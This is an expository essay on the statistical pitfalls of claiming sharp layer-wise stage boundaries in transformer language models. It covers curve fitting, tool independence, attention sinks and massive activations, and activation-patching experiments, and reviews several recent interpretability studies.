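Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether a gradual rise in averaged brain activity reflects gradual rises or abrupt steps on individual trials. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* describes evidence that single neurons may jump to a high level of activity during a decision while the population average rises gradually. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared two brain areas in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Activity in the two areas looked similar when averaged over trials, apart from a burst in one area shortly before the eye movement, but its dynamics differed on single trials.

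Individual learning curves can be abrupt or gradual. Charles Gallistel and colleagues argued that average learning curves look gradual because individual animals learn abruptly but at different times. *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens connects reward-predictive cues to approach* adapted the group's method to find the trial at which each animal began to respond consistently. But Justin Harris fitted curves to individual rats' responses as they learned to approach a food dispenser, and found that responding often began after a delay and then increased fairly gradually. Averages can hide steps, so individual curves are worth examining, but they may be gradual too.

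For a transformer, the most direct method is to fit a logistic curve to each prompt, with its own midpoint t_i and width. Single profiles are noisy, and a fit can mistake one noisy value for a sharp jump, so the separate widths tend to be too small. A joint fit reduces this error by letting each prompt have its own levels and midpoint while all prompts share the same s:

y_il = a_i + b_i / (1 + exp(−(l − t_i) / s))

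This extends the random-changepoint model by estimating the width of the change instead of assuming a step. If the width might also differ between prompts, the researcher can let s vary between them.

Researchers can also check without fitting a curve, by finding the layers at which each prompt's profile has completed 25 and 75 per cent of its change. These layers are the same if the profile changes in a single step, and half the transition width apart if it follows a logistic ramp. Because the distance is calculated within each prompt, its average isn't affected if the change occurs at different layers in different prompts.

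Researchers can also *align* the curves by shifting each one so that its break falls at layer 0, then averaging them. If every prompt's curve has a step, the aligned average will show a step that the ordinary average hid. But alignment can also create a step from random variation. Suppose each prompt's score rises by an average of 1 per layer over the 31 intervals between 32 layers, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest rise in a typical prompt will be about 3.1. If the researcher aligns the prompts at their largest rises, the average will jump by about 3.1 at layer 0 and rise by only about 0.9 at each layer on either side. This would look like good evidence of a boundary, even though every layer contributes equally on average.

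Using Kangaslahti and colleagues' break rule for alignment carries the same risk. The rule places each break where the curve's rate of change increases most, and every curve has such a point.

A researcher can avoid this problem by locating the break with one set of measurements and drawing the aligned curve with another. Running the same prompt twice doesn't give a second set, because the model normally produces the same activations both times. The researcher could write two versions of each prompt, find the break in version A, and align the curve for version B at that layer. In the example above, if the variation in version B is independent of that in version A, the jump of 3.1 falls to the ordinary rise of 1. A real step at the same layer in both versions would still appear in the curve.

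This check can also reject a real step, because the step may fall at slightly different layers in the two versions. If the error in location has a standard deviation of one layer, a perfect step in version B will look 2.6 layers wide after alignment, which exceeds a two-layer limit. The researcher should therefore run the procedure on simulated steps and ramps with realistic noise, and compare the held-out curve with both.

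### When width and location cannot be separated

Noise sometimes makes it impossible to tell abrupt steps at scattered layers from gradual ramps at the same layer. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* used Bayesian models to classify single trials, and found that about half fitted a ramp best and half fitted a step. It treats this result as ambiguous and argues for ramps from other evidence, including how raising the threshold changes when the signal crosses it. It also cites work in which the choice of sampling distribution reversed the classification of simulated data whose true shape was known.

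If the procedure labels half the prompts as steps and half as ramps, the true proportions may be different, because it can mislabel both kinds. Suppose it labels 80 per cent of simulated steps as steps, but also 30 per cent of simulated ramps. If it then labels half of the real prompts as steps, the best estimate is that 40 per cent of them are. If it labelled half of the simulated steps and half of the simulated ramps as steps, its result on the real prompts would give no information about how many are steps.

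Even then, the average curve limits the possibilities. If W is the width of the average curve, w the width for a single prompt and σ the standard deviation of the locations, then approximately

W² = w² + (2.56σ)²

A transition 7.7 layers wide in the averaged curve could come from perfect steps whose locations have a spread of 3 layers, from ramps 5.7 layers wide with a spread of 2, or from ramps 7.7 layers wide that all occur at the same place. The researcher should report this range of combinations, not just the one that fits slightly better than the others.

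None of these combinations is a sharp boundary shared by all prompts, so a wide average curve is enough to reject the claim that one exists, although individual prompts may still change abruptly. If the average curve is narrow, with W at most 2 layers, and the prompts all change in the same direction, then each prompt's transition is typically no more than about 2 layers wide and the transition locations have a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 layers. The researcher then doesn't need to align the curves.

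A different problem arises when the profile is still rising steeply at the last layer. The logistic curve can then fit it equally well with a small total change centred just before the last layer or a much larger one centred beyond it. Because the data don't include a final level, the 10 and 90 per cent points can't be calculated, and the width is undefined in practice. The researcher can still report the layer where the rise begins and how much of it occurs in each remaining layer, but has no basis for calling the change a completed transition.

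## Checking whether independent tools find the same layer

A narrow transition in one depth profile may be an artifact of the tool that measured it, so researchers usually check whether other tools find a change at the same layer. However, some well-documented agreements between tools have a single cause.

### What makes tools independent

Two tools are independent to the extent that what distorts one's results does not distort the other's. Tools with different formulas can still fail this test. For example, effective rank and the share of variance in the strongest direction are both computed from the same singular values, so one very long vector distorts both.

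Philosophers of science call this *robustness*. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that if we can detect something in several independent ways, it is probably real. He also warned that robustness can be illusory. For example, several mathematical models implied that natural selection between groups of animals was too weak to matter, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it weak. Jonah Schupbach (2018) proposed a more practical criterion: a new test adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jittering in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Testing more plants could not have ruled that out, but testing powdered minerals did. Similarly, if two measures that include a text's first token agree on a layer, a third that also includes it adds little, but one that excludes it could rule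 out the possibility that the token caused the agreement.

Shared errors also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose three tools each estimate the true layer with an error whose standard deviation is 3 layers. If the errors are independent, the difference between any two estimates has a standard deviation of 4.2 layers, and the average of all three has a standard error of 1.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3 layers, but the standard error of the average rises to 2.9.

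The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske designed a test for this problem in 1959, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations. Two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate, and more strongly than one method's scores for two different traits. For layers, the traits could be two proposed boundaries, such as the start of compression and the start of prediction, and the researcher could locate each boundary in 20 models with both a geometric measure and an intervention. Suppose the two methods' estimates of the same boundary correlate at 0.7, but the geometric measure's estimates of the two different boundaries correlate at 0.8. The geometric measure may then simply place everything early in some models and late in others. The researcher should use relative depth or compare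 models with equal numbers of layers, because otherwise all the estimates will rise together in deeper models.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, combined five diagnostics to find a "workspace band", the middle layers in which a model holds intermediate concepts. They combined them so that no single noisy diagnostic could determine a boundary. The band ran from layer 4 to 29 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 34 to 75 in Llama-3.3-70B. All five diagnostics, including the CKA comparison, depend on the J-lens, which reads a layer through an estimate of its average effect on the final layer. An error in that estimate could affect all five, so they are not independent findings of a boundary at layer 4 or layer 34. The band is still suitable for the paper's own purpose, because Gong and colleagues needed only a fixed range of layers for testing their method, and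 they chose it before looking at the test results.

### How often tools agree by chance

Suppose that three tools each pick one of n layers at random. The chance that all three picks fall within three consecutive layers is

P = (19n − 30) / n³

For 32 layers this is 578 out of 32,768, or 1.8 per cent. Agreement that close would be impressive if the tools could have picked any layer.

Most tools are not equally likely to pick every layer. Search methods usually leave out the first and last layers, and a two-level fit to a drifting profile tends to put the break near the middle. If all three tools pick among the same ten middle layers, the chance of agreement rises to 16 per cent. If two of the tools share an error that makes them always pick the same layer, there are only two independent picks, and the chance is 15 per cent even with all 32 layers available. If both problems occur, the chance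 is 44 per cent.

These figures determine how strongly agreement between the tools supports a boundary. Suppose that three tools would agree 80 per cent of the time if a boundary existed. Agreement is then about 45 times as likely with a boundary as without one if the tools could land on any of 32 layers, but only 5 times as likely if they all tend to land on the same ten.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Six tools form 20 groups of three. If each tool's result were a random one of the 32 layers, an average of 0.35 of these groups would agree by chance, so a researcher who tries six tools and reports only the three that match has very little evidence for a boundary. The report should list every tool tried, including those that found no change.

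Random-walk surrogates give a more realistic estimate than the formula of how often the tools would agree by chance. The researcher runs all the tools on the same surrogates, which preserves any correlation between their errors, and counts how often they agree. This works only for tools that just read vectors, because interventions need a working model.

### Three profiles with one cause

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report one of the clearest agreements in the literature. They measured three quantities at every layer of six models, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The first was the entropy H of the singular values, which is the logarithm of effective rank. The second was the norm (length) of the first token's vector. The third was the sink rate, the share of a layer's attention heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention on average. It measures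 *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning.

Entropy collapsed and the sink rate rose towards 1 where the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. The correlation between changes in norm and changes in the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. The pattern also appeared in code, prose and harder mathematics. In Pythia models, the three changes emerged together after about 1,000 training steps.

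By the calculation above, three tools choosing freely would rarely agree so well. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also proved that the first two could hardly disagree. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors x_0, x_1 and so on. Write M for the squared length of the first token's vector and R for the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If θ_i is the angle between x_i and x_0, define

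α = (1/R) Σ |x_i|² cos² θ_i

with the sum running over every token except the first. This lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the other tokens point along the same line as the first. The theorem is

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where σ_1 is the largest singular value of X. The proof is short. The square of the largest singular value is the most that the squared projections of the rows onto any one direction can add up to. Choosing the direction of x_0 gives exactly M + αR, so the maximum can't be smaller.

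The total of all the squared singular values is M + R. The strongest direction's share is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

and a large share for one direction leaves little room for entropy:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

where r is the number of singular values and p is at least 1/r. The right side is the entropy when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, which is the most entropy the matrix could have.

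In a text of 100 tokens, the first vector might be 100 times as long as each of the others and at right angles to them. If the others have length 1, then M is 10,000, R is 99, and p is 0.990. The entropy then can't exceed 0.14 bits, however the other 99 vectors are oriented relative to each other. With 100 equally strong directions, it would be 6.6 bits.

In Pythia-410M the bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle ones, where the first token's squared length was close to the square of the largest singular value. In those middle layers the entropy profile adds almost no information to the norm profile, so the two count as one tool.

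The theorem doesn't cover attention sinks, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection by intervention. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The token's norm then stayed within twice that of the others. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1, stayed at zero throughout the model. The paper gives the entropy values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute level. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one step. Removing one step only reduced the compression, while removing all of them eliminated it.

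This is stronger evidence than agreement alone because it identifies what the measures have in common. It also reduces the number of independent findings from three to one, or slightly more than one, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which sinks persisted after the compression disappeared.

Even measures with a common cause can fail in different ways, as Gemma 7B shows. Its first token has a high norm from the start. The imbalance arises because the other tokens' norms fall, and it disappears when they rise again in the late layers. Entropy reflects this change because it depends on the ratio c, but a plot of the first token's norm alone would not show it.

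### A boundary between stages or an event in one token

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in each of a range of models to one layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. Before this layer, the first token's values are similar in size to those of other tokens. Within it, the normalisation step before the MLP amplifies the first token much more than the rest, and the MLP then amplifies it again, for a total increase of several hundred times. Attention sinks appear in the next layer, and later layers carry the large vector forward in the residual stream almost unchanged.

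This step is about as sharp as a layer-by-layer measurement can show. It is less clear whether it is a boundary between stages, because it occurs in one token that carries almost no information about the text. Shi and colleagues found that once the massive activation had formed, the first token's vector had nearly the same direction and length for different inputs.

Some of this constancy follows from the architecture. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector depends on nothing that comes later. If every text opens with the same start marker, the marker's vector at any given layer is identical across texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that the transition in Pythia-410M always comes at layer 5, whatever the input, and suggest that the mechanism is architectural. With a fixed start marker, however, the massive activation on that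 marker has to appear at the same layer in every prompt. Resampling prompts would then give a confidence interval of zero width without adding any evidence. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so the constancy there is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of using the same first token.

The best argument for a stage boundary is that the event affects other tokens through attention. Once a head sends most of its attention to the first token, it moves little information between the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this with a mixing score, the average entropy of each token's attention. The score fell from above 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. It isn't independent of the sink rate, since a head that concentrates on one token must have low attention entropy, but it describes a change in how the model processes the whole text.

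The rest of the Mix-Compress-Refine account has less support from separate tools. It places the compressed stage between about 20 and 85 per cent of depth, although in some models the mixing stage before it lasts only one layer. If a new stage begins where compression does, we might expect other measures to change there too. But on multiple-choice questions, logit-lens accuracy in the larger models stayed roughly flat until 40 to 60 per cent of depth, then rose sharply. The tuned lens gave a similar result. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues chose not to treat this rise as the start of another stage because no massive activation appears or disappears there. Under that rule, measures that respond to massive activations will always match the boundaries, and a change in another measure elsewhere can't count as evidence against them.

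The compressed stage also ends less abruptly than it begins. The other tokens' norms start to grow at around 40 to 60 per cent of depth, long before the proposed boundary at 85 per cent.

Measures that leave out the first token can even give the opposite result. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 short texts at a time through five 32-layer models. They used only the last token of each text to estimate *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying among its neighbours. In four of the models, including Llama-3-8B, dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 until about layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high from layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words lowered the peak considerably.

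Llama-3-8B therefore appears compressed from its first layer when measured by entropy, and unusually high-dimensional from layer 6 or 7 when measured by intrinsic dimension. Both results can be correct because entropy compares the tokens within one text, where the first token dominates, whereas intrinsic dimension compares the last tokens of thousands of texts. A report that a model's representations "compress in the middle" needs to state which vectors were measured.

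### Where different measures meet

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) compared tools that have less in common. One used brain scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. A linear model predicted their brain activity from each language model layer's activations for the same words, and the layer's score was the accuracy of that prediction. The other measures were intrinsic dimension, the tuned lens's next-token loss, and CKA between layers.

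Of the 24 layers in OPT-1.3B, layer 17 best predicted brain activity. At about the same layer, intrinsic dimension peaked and the tuned-lens loss began to fall steeply. Layers before that point also did not resemble those after it, as measured by CKA. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a sharp transition from building an abstract representation to predicting the next word.

This agreement is more informative than the one between norm and entropy because the brain scans are an outside source of data, with noise unrelated to transformers. The brain and dimension scores also use the vectors of current or final words, so a massive activation on the first token can't dominate them directly. But every measure still depends on the same model's residual stream, so a change in how OPT stores information could shift them all even if the processing stage stays the same.

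The evidence that the boundary is sharp is weaker. Cheng and Antonello support the match between brain prediction and dimension with correlations across layers, which were 0.85 to 0.96 for intrinsic dimension in the four models tested. Smooth curves with no step can correlate this strongly even if they peak at different layers. For example, two identical parabolas over 25 points (the embedding and 24 layers) have a correlation of 0.85 if their peaks are two layers apart, and 0.73 if they are three apart.

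The transition was also more gradual in Pythia-6.9B, the only model from a second family. In that model, one alternative measure of dimension, the participation ratio, had a correlation of −0.05 with brain prediction, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 in the OPT models. The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along each main direction. Squaring gives the largest variances extra weight, so a few dominant directions can hide changes in all the others. That may explain the near-zero correlation, but the result also shows that whether the tools agree can depend on how dimension is measured.

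Training provides better evidence that the match isn't accidental. In Pythia-6.9B, the peak in intrinsic dimension moved during training and settled at layer 13, the layer that also best predicted brain activity. Because the peak moved, the architecture can't have fixed its location.

### A bottleneck that comes long before the answer

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, looked for stages in how models answer multiple-choice questions. The method calculates a *token covariance map* for each prompt and layer. If H is the matrix of token vectors and H̃ is the same matrix after subtracting the average vector, the map is

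C = H̃ H̃ᵀ / D

where D is the length of each vector. Each entry measures how strongly two tokens vary together, so a researcher can compare the blocks that correspond to the question and to each answer option. The effective rank of the map shows how many patterns of tokens it mainly contains.

Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, effective rank fell to a minimum inside the model and then rose again. Eliasof interprets this as compression followed by comparison of the options. Most of the analysis sampled only five depths, but in the three models checked at every layer, the minimum stayed at the same layer when the prompts were reworded or the options were reordered or replaced. The compressed region also barely changed when the model was asked to inspect the options without choosing one.

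That stability supports the measurement, but either compression of the question or a massive activation on the first token could explain it. Later text in the prompt can't affect the first token, so changing the options wouldn't move its massive activation. Other details also fit the massive activation explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum was near a relative depth of 0.11, around layer 3. In Qwen2 7B, an earlier model from the same family, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove MLP contributions at layers 3 and 4 to prevent the massive activation. Eliasof found that the MLP lowered effective rank at the minimum, while attention raised it.

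Eliasof's centred cosine control does not exclude this explanation. The control scales every token's vector to the same length, and 91 per cent of profiles still had their minimum inside the model, but it subtracts the average vector before rescaling. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another, the first with length 1,000 and the others with length 1. The first token alone gives the average vector a length of 10. After subtraction, every other token points mostly away from the first, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Rescaling doesn't change the angles between vectors, so the map still looks compressed. To avoid this, a researcher should leave out the first token before centring, or rescale the vectors first.

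Other tools identify different layers as important. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers read out from intermediate layers were most accurate at a relative depth of about 0.74 (around layer 20), some 17 layers after the minimum. Eliasof treats this as the order the theory predicts, with compression before comparison, but a peak anywhere in the later part of the model would also fit that prediction.

Eliasof also simplified the token vectors at one layer at a time, from six layers before the minimum to six after it, and measured how much this disturbed the comparison between options at the top of the model. The layer where simplification disturbed the comparison most was within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings, compared with about three expected by chance. Random noise of the same size disturbed the comparison as much as simplification did, or slightly more. Eliasof therefore claims a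 role for the compressed region as a whole, not for any particular layer.

### When readable and used are different layers

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found that information is easiest to separate and removing it has the most effect at different layers. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. They used system prompts to get the model to agree out of warmth, to flatter, or to avoid conflict, and compared its activations in the three conditions.

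Four measures of separation all peaked at layer 18. Each compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them, so together they count as one finding. The researchers then removed the directions specific to each kind of sycophancy and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. They scaled the result so that 0 meant no more effect than removing random directions and 1 meant as much effect as zeroing the whole layer. The effect was largest at layer 22 for warmth, at 0.063, and at layer 26 for conflict avoidance, at 0.044. At layer 18 both were below 0.003. The flattery score never exceeded 0.017.

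The reported lag is 4 to 8 layers, but the researchers sampled only layers 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 34. If each curve has a single peak, separation could peak anywhere from layer 15 to layer 21, and the effect of removing the warmth directions could peak from layer 19 to layer 25. The true lag for warmth could be as long as 10 layers, or the removal effect could peak up to two layers before separation does. For conflict avoidance, the lag is between 2 and 14 layers. Measuring every layer from 14 to 30 would determine both lags.

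Such a lag may be real and useful to know about. A model has to represent something before it can act on it, so separation and causal effect may peak at different layers. But a researcher who accepts any lag after seeing the results can claim that almost any two tools agree. Researchers whose theory predicts a delay should state the expected number of layers in advance.

### Choosing tools and removing the shared cause

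No standard procedure exists for this comparison, but these cases suggest one.

1. For each tool, write down which tokens it uses, whether long vectors count for more, which lens or probe it depends on, and what could produce a false step.
2. Group the tools that one error could mislead, and count each group as a single piece of evidence. First-token norm and all-token entropy belong together, as do different scores from the same lens.
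3. Choose tools from at least three groups. One could be the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors and another a tuned-lens score. The third should not depend on reading the residual stream. It could be a count of neuron types based on the weights, or an intervention such as the patching that matched the tuned lens in Pythia-6.9B.
4. State the tolerance and any expected lag before looking at the profiles.
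5. Estimate the layer and transition width separately for each tool, and allow each tool to find no boundary.
6. Remove the most likely shared cause and repeat the whole analysis.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, carried out the last step on image networks. The CKA maps of large networks showed a big block of very similar layers, much like the blocks that suggest stages in a transformer. A small group of images with a shared feature, such as a blue background, had very large activations in those layers. When the researchers left out the most dominant 10 per cent of images, the block vanished in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1 per cent was enough. The dominant images varied with the training seed, with blue backgrounds in one network and white in another. The researchers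 could also train networks that lacked the block but were just as accurate on new images.

The researcher should start by removing the first token and any other token whose vector is, for example, more than ten times as long as the median, because some heads use another token as an attention sink. The next step is to remove outlier dimensions. As a control, the researcher should instead remove the same number of ordinary tokens or dimensions, which should have little effect.

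A researcher needs two tests to interpret a step in the measure. Leaving a token out of the measurement shows whether the measure depended on that token. Preventing the token's massive activation inside the model shows whether that activation changes how the model processes other tokens.

| Step after leaving the token out of the measure | Step after preventing the massive activation | Likely explanation |
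|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | Vanishes | An event in one token |
| Remains | Vanishes | The event changes the processing of other tokens |
| Remains | Remains | Something else changes at that layer |

The second test requires checking that the model still predicts text well, because a damaged model could lose a boundary for unrelated reasons. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' intervention in LLaMA3 8B is a test of this kind, and repeating it while measuring only the other tokens would show which row applies.

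If the tools still identify the same layer without the shared cause, the case for a boundary is much stronger. If they instead identify layers 5, 17 and 24, a real change may occur at each, but the claim that processing switches from one kind to another at a single layer has failed.

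## Intervening before and after the proposed boundary

A depth profile can change at a layer without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, the researcher alters a vector or removes a component at one layer, lets the layers above run as usual, and records how the output changes. If one kind of processing replaces another at layer 20, the same edit should have different kinds of effects below and above that layer. Suppose the lower layers identify the prompt's task and the upper layers choose an answer. If the researcher puts a vector from a different task into a lower layer, the model can still identify the original task. In an upper layer, the layers that identify the task have already run, so the model should give an answer for the other task.

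Several experiments have found that intervening before the proposed boundary has a different effect from intervening after it. But some difference has to appear in every transformer, whether or not the model works in stages.

### Why every patching curve contains a transition

Activation patching copies a vector from a *source run* into a *target run*. Suppose both prompts end in the same token, such as a colon, and the researcher copies the whole vector at that position, where the model predicts the next token. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the token (and in some models on its position), so copying it changes nothing. After the last layer, the vector alone determines the prediction, so the target run gives the same answer as the source run.

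Let m be the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the target run's answer. A patch at layer l transfers the following share of the difference between the two runs:

R(l) = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target)

R is 0 at the input and 1 after the last layer in every model, even one with random weights. It must rise somewhere in between, so the rise itself is not evidence of a boundary.

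Patching an earlier token gives the reverse pattern. If the prompts differ only in that one word, "Russia" in one and "Japan" in the other, copying its vector at the input turns one prompt into the other, so R starts at 1. Nothing uses the vector after the last layer, so R ends at 0. For other common edits, R is also fixed at one or both ends.

| Edit | Effect at the bottom of the model | Effect at the top |
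|---|---|---|
| Copy the last token's vector, with the same last token in both prompts | None | Complete |
| Copy the vector of the only token that differs between the prompts | Complete | None |
| Block attention to the prompt's examples from layer l upwards | Same as never reading the examples | None |
| Skip layer l at early tokens and measure the effect on later tokens | Not fixed | None |

The answer flips at a single layer even if m rises by the same amount at every layer, so a sudden change of answer is not evidence for a boundary either. Only the number of layers over which a continuous score changes, the location of that change, and the kind of effect the edit has can support a boundary.

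Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, exchanged vectors between sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses. They measured the share of the model's ten most likely next tokens that then matched those of the source sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, the share in three models was 0.23 to 0.34 in the early layers, 0.66 to 0.79 in the middle and 0.95 to 0.97 in the late layers. They take the late value as causal evidence that late-layer representations determine the output. But if the prediction comes from the position that received the vector, the share must reach 1 at the last layer in any model. The middle value is more informative because it shows that most of the transfer is possible well before the end. It gives little information about where the change occurs,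 because they averaged over groups of layers, and the middle group contained 34 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers.

### Copying one task into another

The cross-task experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closer to testing for stages, because it measures what kind of answer the model gives. They put four worked examples before each question, took a vector from the position that produces the answer in a sentiment question, and copied it into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched a lower layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched an upper one.

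They compared this switch with an estimate from the tuned lens. For multiple-choice questions, they defined the transition layer as the first at which the lens's four top-ranked tokens were the four option letters. For sentiment questions, the two top-ranked tokens had to be "positive" and "negative". The average transition layer matched the patching result in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. The lens estimate for Llama3-8B came too late because "neutral" often ranked in the top two for sentiment questions, although it was not an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes displaced one of the four capitals in multiple-choice questions. A looser definition might restore the match, but a researcher would need to choose it before seeing the patching curve.

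If the two prompts end in the same token, both ends of this curve are fixed, so the switch from letters to sentiment words had to happen at some layer. The match with the lens in three of four models was not guaranteed, because even when the copied vector favours a sentiment word, the remaining layers could still use the multiple-choice examples to restore the letters. They mostly do not, as the two-phase account predicts. Gradual refinement could produce the same result if the later updates are too small to reverse the preference for the sentiment word.

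Gupta and colleagues call the transition clear, but they don't estimate its width or report the number of prompts or a confidence interval for the patching. They also copied vectors in only one direction, from sentiment questions into multiple-choice questions. Two additions would make the test much stronger: copying multiple-choice vectors into sentiment questions to see whether the kind of answer switches at the same layer, and checking whether the letters the model still gives after an early patch are correct. If the model still answers with a letter after a patch at layer 12, but no longer with the correct one, the answer format and the choice of answer have different boundaries.

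### Blocking attention to the examples

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) asked at which layer a model no longer needs its examples. They gave four models five translated sentences followed by a new sentence to translate between English and French. They used the neutral labels "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to infer the task from the examples or from an instruction. They blocked all attention to the examples from layer l upwards by adding minus infinity to the attention scores, which makes the attention weights zero. They repeated this for every l and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap in words and phrases with a reference translation.

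Blocking attention from a low layer upwards left BLEU near zero. In the middle layers, moving the block up by one layer sometimes raised BLEU by more than 20 points. Above that, BLEU levelled off and the examples made almost no difference. This plateau began at about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and at layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In both the basic and the chat version of Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, it began at about layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. The number of examples had little effect on where the plateau began in the two models tested for this.

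The setup guarantees the rise but not the early plateau, because blocking the examples from the first layer removes them entirely and blocking them only above the last layer removes nothing. In Llama 7B, 14 or more layers could still have used the examples, but the task did not require it.

The models still need the sentence to be translated after the examples stop mattering. Sia and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the entire prompt, including that sentence. The models needed that attention until much higher layers, and GPT-Neo and Llama never matched their normal performance with any such block in place. This is good evidence that the models use the examples and the sentence at different depths, and that they haven't just finished processing all their input by the time the examples stop mattering.

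The evidence that the change is abrupt is weaker. BLEU gives a translation in the wrong language a score of almost zero, even if the model nearly chose the right one, so the score can jump when a small change in probabilities changes the output language. The log-probability of the reference translation would show how gradual the underlying change is. The main text gives neither the number of test sentences nor a confidence interval. Even a sharp change would not be a single boundary for the whole model, because its location differs by four layers between the two directions of translation.

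Attention sinks may cause part of the damage, because blocking attention to the first token forces many heads to attend elsewhere. Leaving the first token visible would show how much of the damage comes from the missing examples.

### Skipping layers and measuring later tokens

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how the updates of the layers above changed. If u_l is the update that layer l normally adds to the residual stream, and ū_l is its update after the skip, the relative change is

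|ū_l − u_l| / |u_l|

They measured the effect of skipping a layer in two ways. In the first, they skipped the layer at every token and measured the effect on all tokens. In the second, they skipped it only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after that position. The second version shows whether a layer produces anything that later tokens use.

In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the processing of later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on them, apart from a few layers at the very top. Skipping upper layers still changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping lower layers did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half only refines the current prediction.

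This is a difference in the kind of effect, as a boundary between stages requires. The effect on later tokens almost disappeared while about 40 layers above the skipped layer could still have used its output. The effect has to reach zero at the last layer, because no layer above it can pass its output on to later tokens, but it could have fallen evenly up to that point.

Csordás and colleagues got a similar result from a related edit. On single prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's vector with the average vector for that layer. In an arithmetic problem, replacing any token's vector had an effect until about the middle of the model and hardly any afterwards. The effect had to disappear by the last layer, but it could have lasted past the middle.

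It remains uncertain how abrupt the change is. The skipping results come from ten school mathematics problems and include no confidence interval or estimate of the change's width. Each value is the maximum over all tokens and prompts. A low value is persuasive because it means no token in the sample showed a large effect, but a high value may come from one unusual token. Maxima also tend to grow with sample size, so values from ten prompts would not be comparable with values from 1,000.

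Skipping an upper layer is also a smaller disturbance, because the layers' updates in the same model become much smaller relative to the residual stream near the middle. The large effect of skipping upper layers on current predictions only partly addresses this concern, because an upper layer's update reaches the current prediction directly through the residual stream but reaches later tokens only through attention.

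The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B but weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the lower layers seemed to work independently of one another, and information began to combine across tokens only at about layer 40. The upper layers again had little effect on later predictions, but the claim that layers in the lower half build on one another's results does not fit this model.

### When information moves to another token

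*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives the most precise layer numbers. It describes a tool for reading and editing the residual stream, tested on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. The researchers used a prompt that listed five countries with their capitals and ended with "Russia". They then replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding vector from a matching prompt about Japan. When they made the replacement at layers up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo", and from layer 22 it answered "Moscow". They call this the *handoff*, the point at which later tokens have already read what they need from the country's token.

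The evidence for a handoff exactly between layers 21 and 22 comes from one pair of prompts. Copying curves averaged over 20 pairs show the handoff in the same region. A smaller edit, which replaced only the part of the vector that represents the old country, also stopped working after layer 21 or 22. At layer 20, this edit gave the new country's capital for 73 per cent of 100 pairs, while a random edit of the same size never did. Zahedi and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for success rates, but not for the layer where the handoff occurs.

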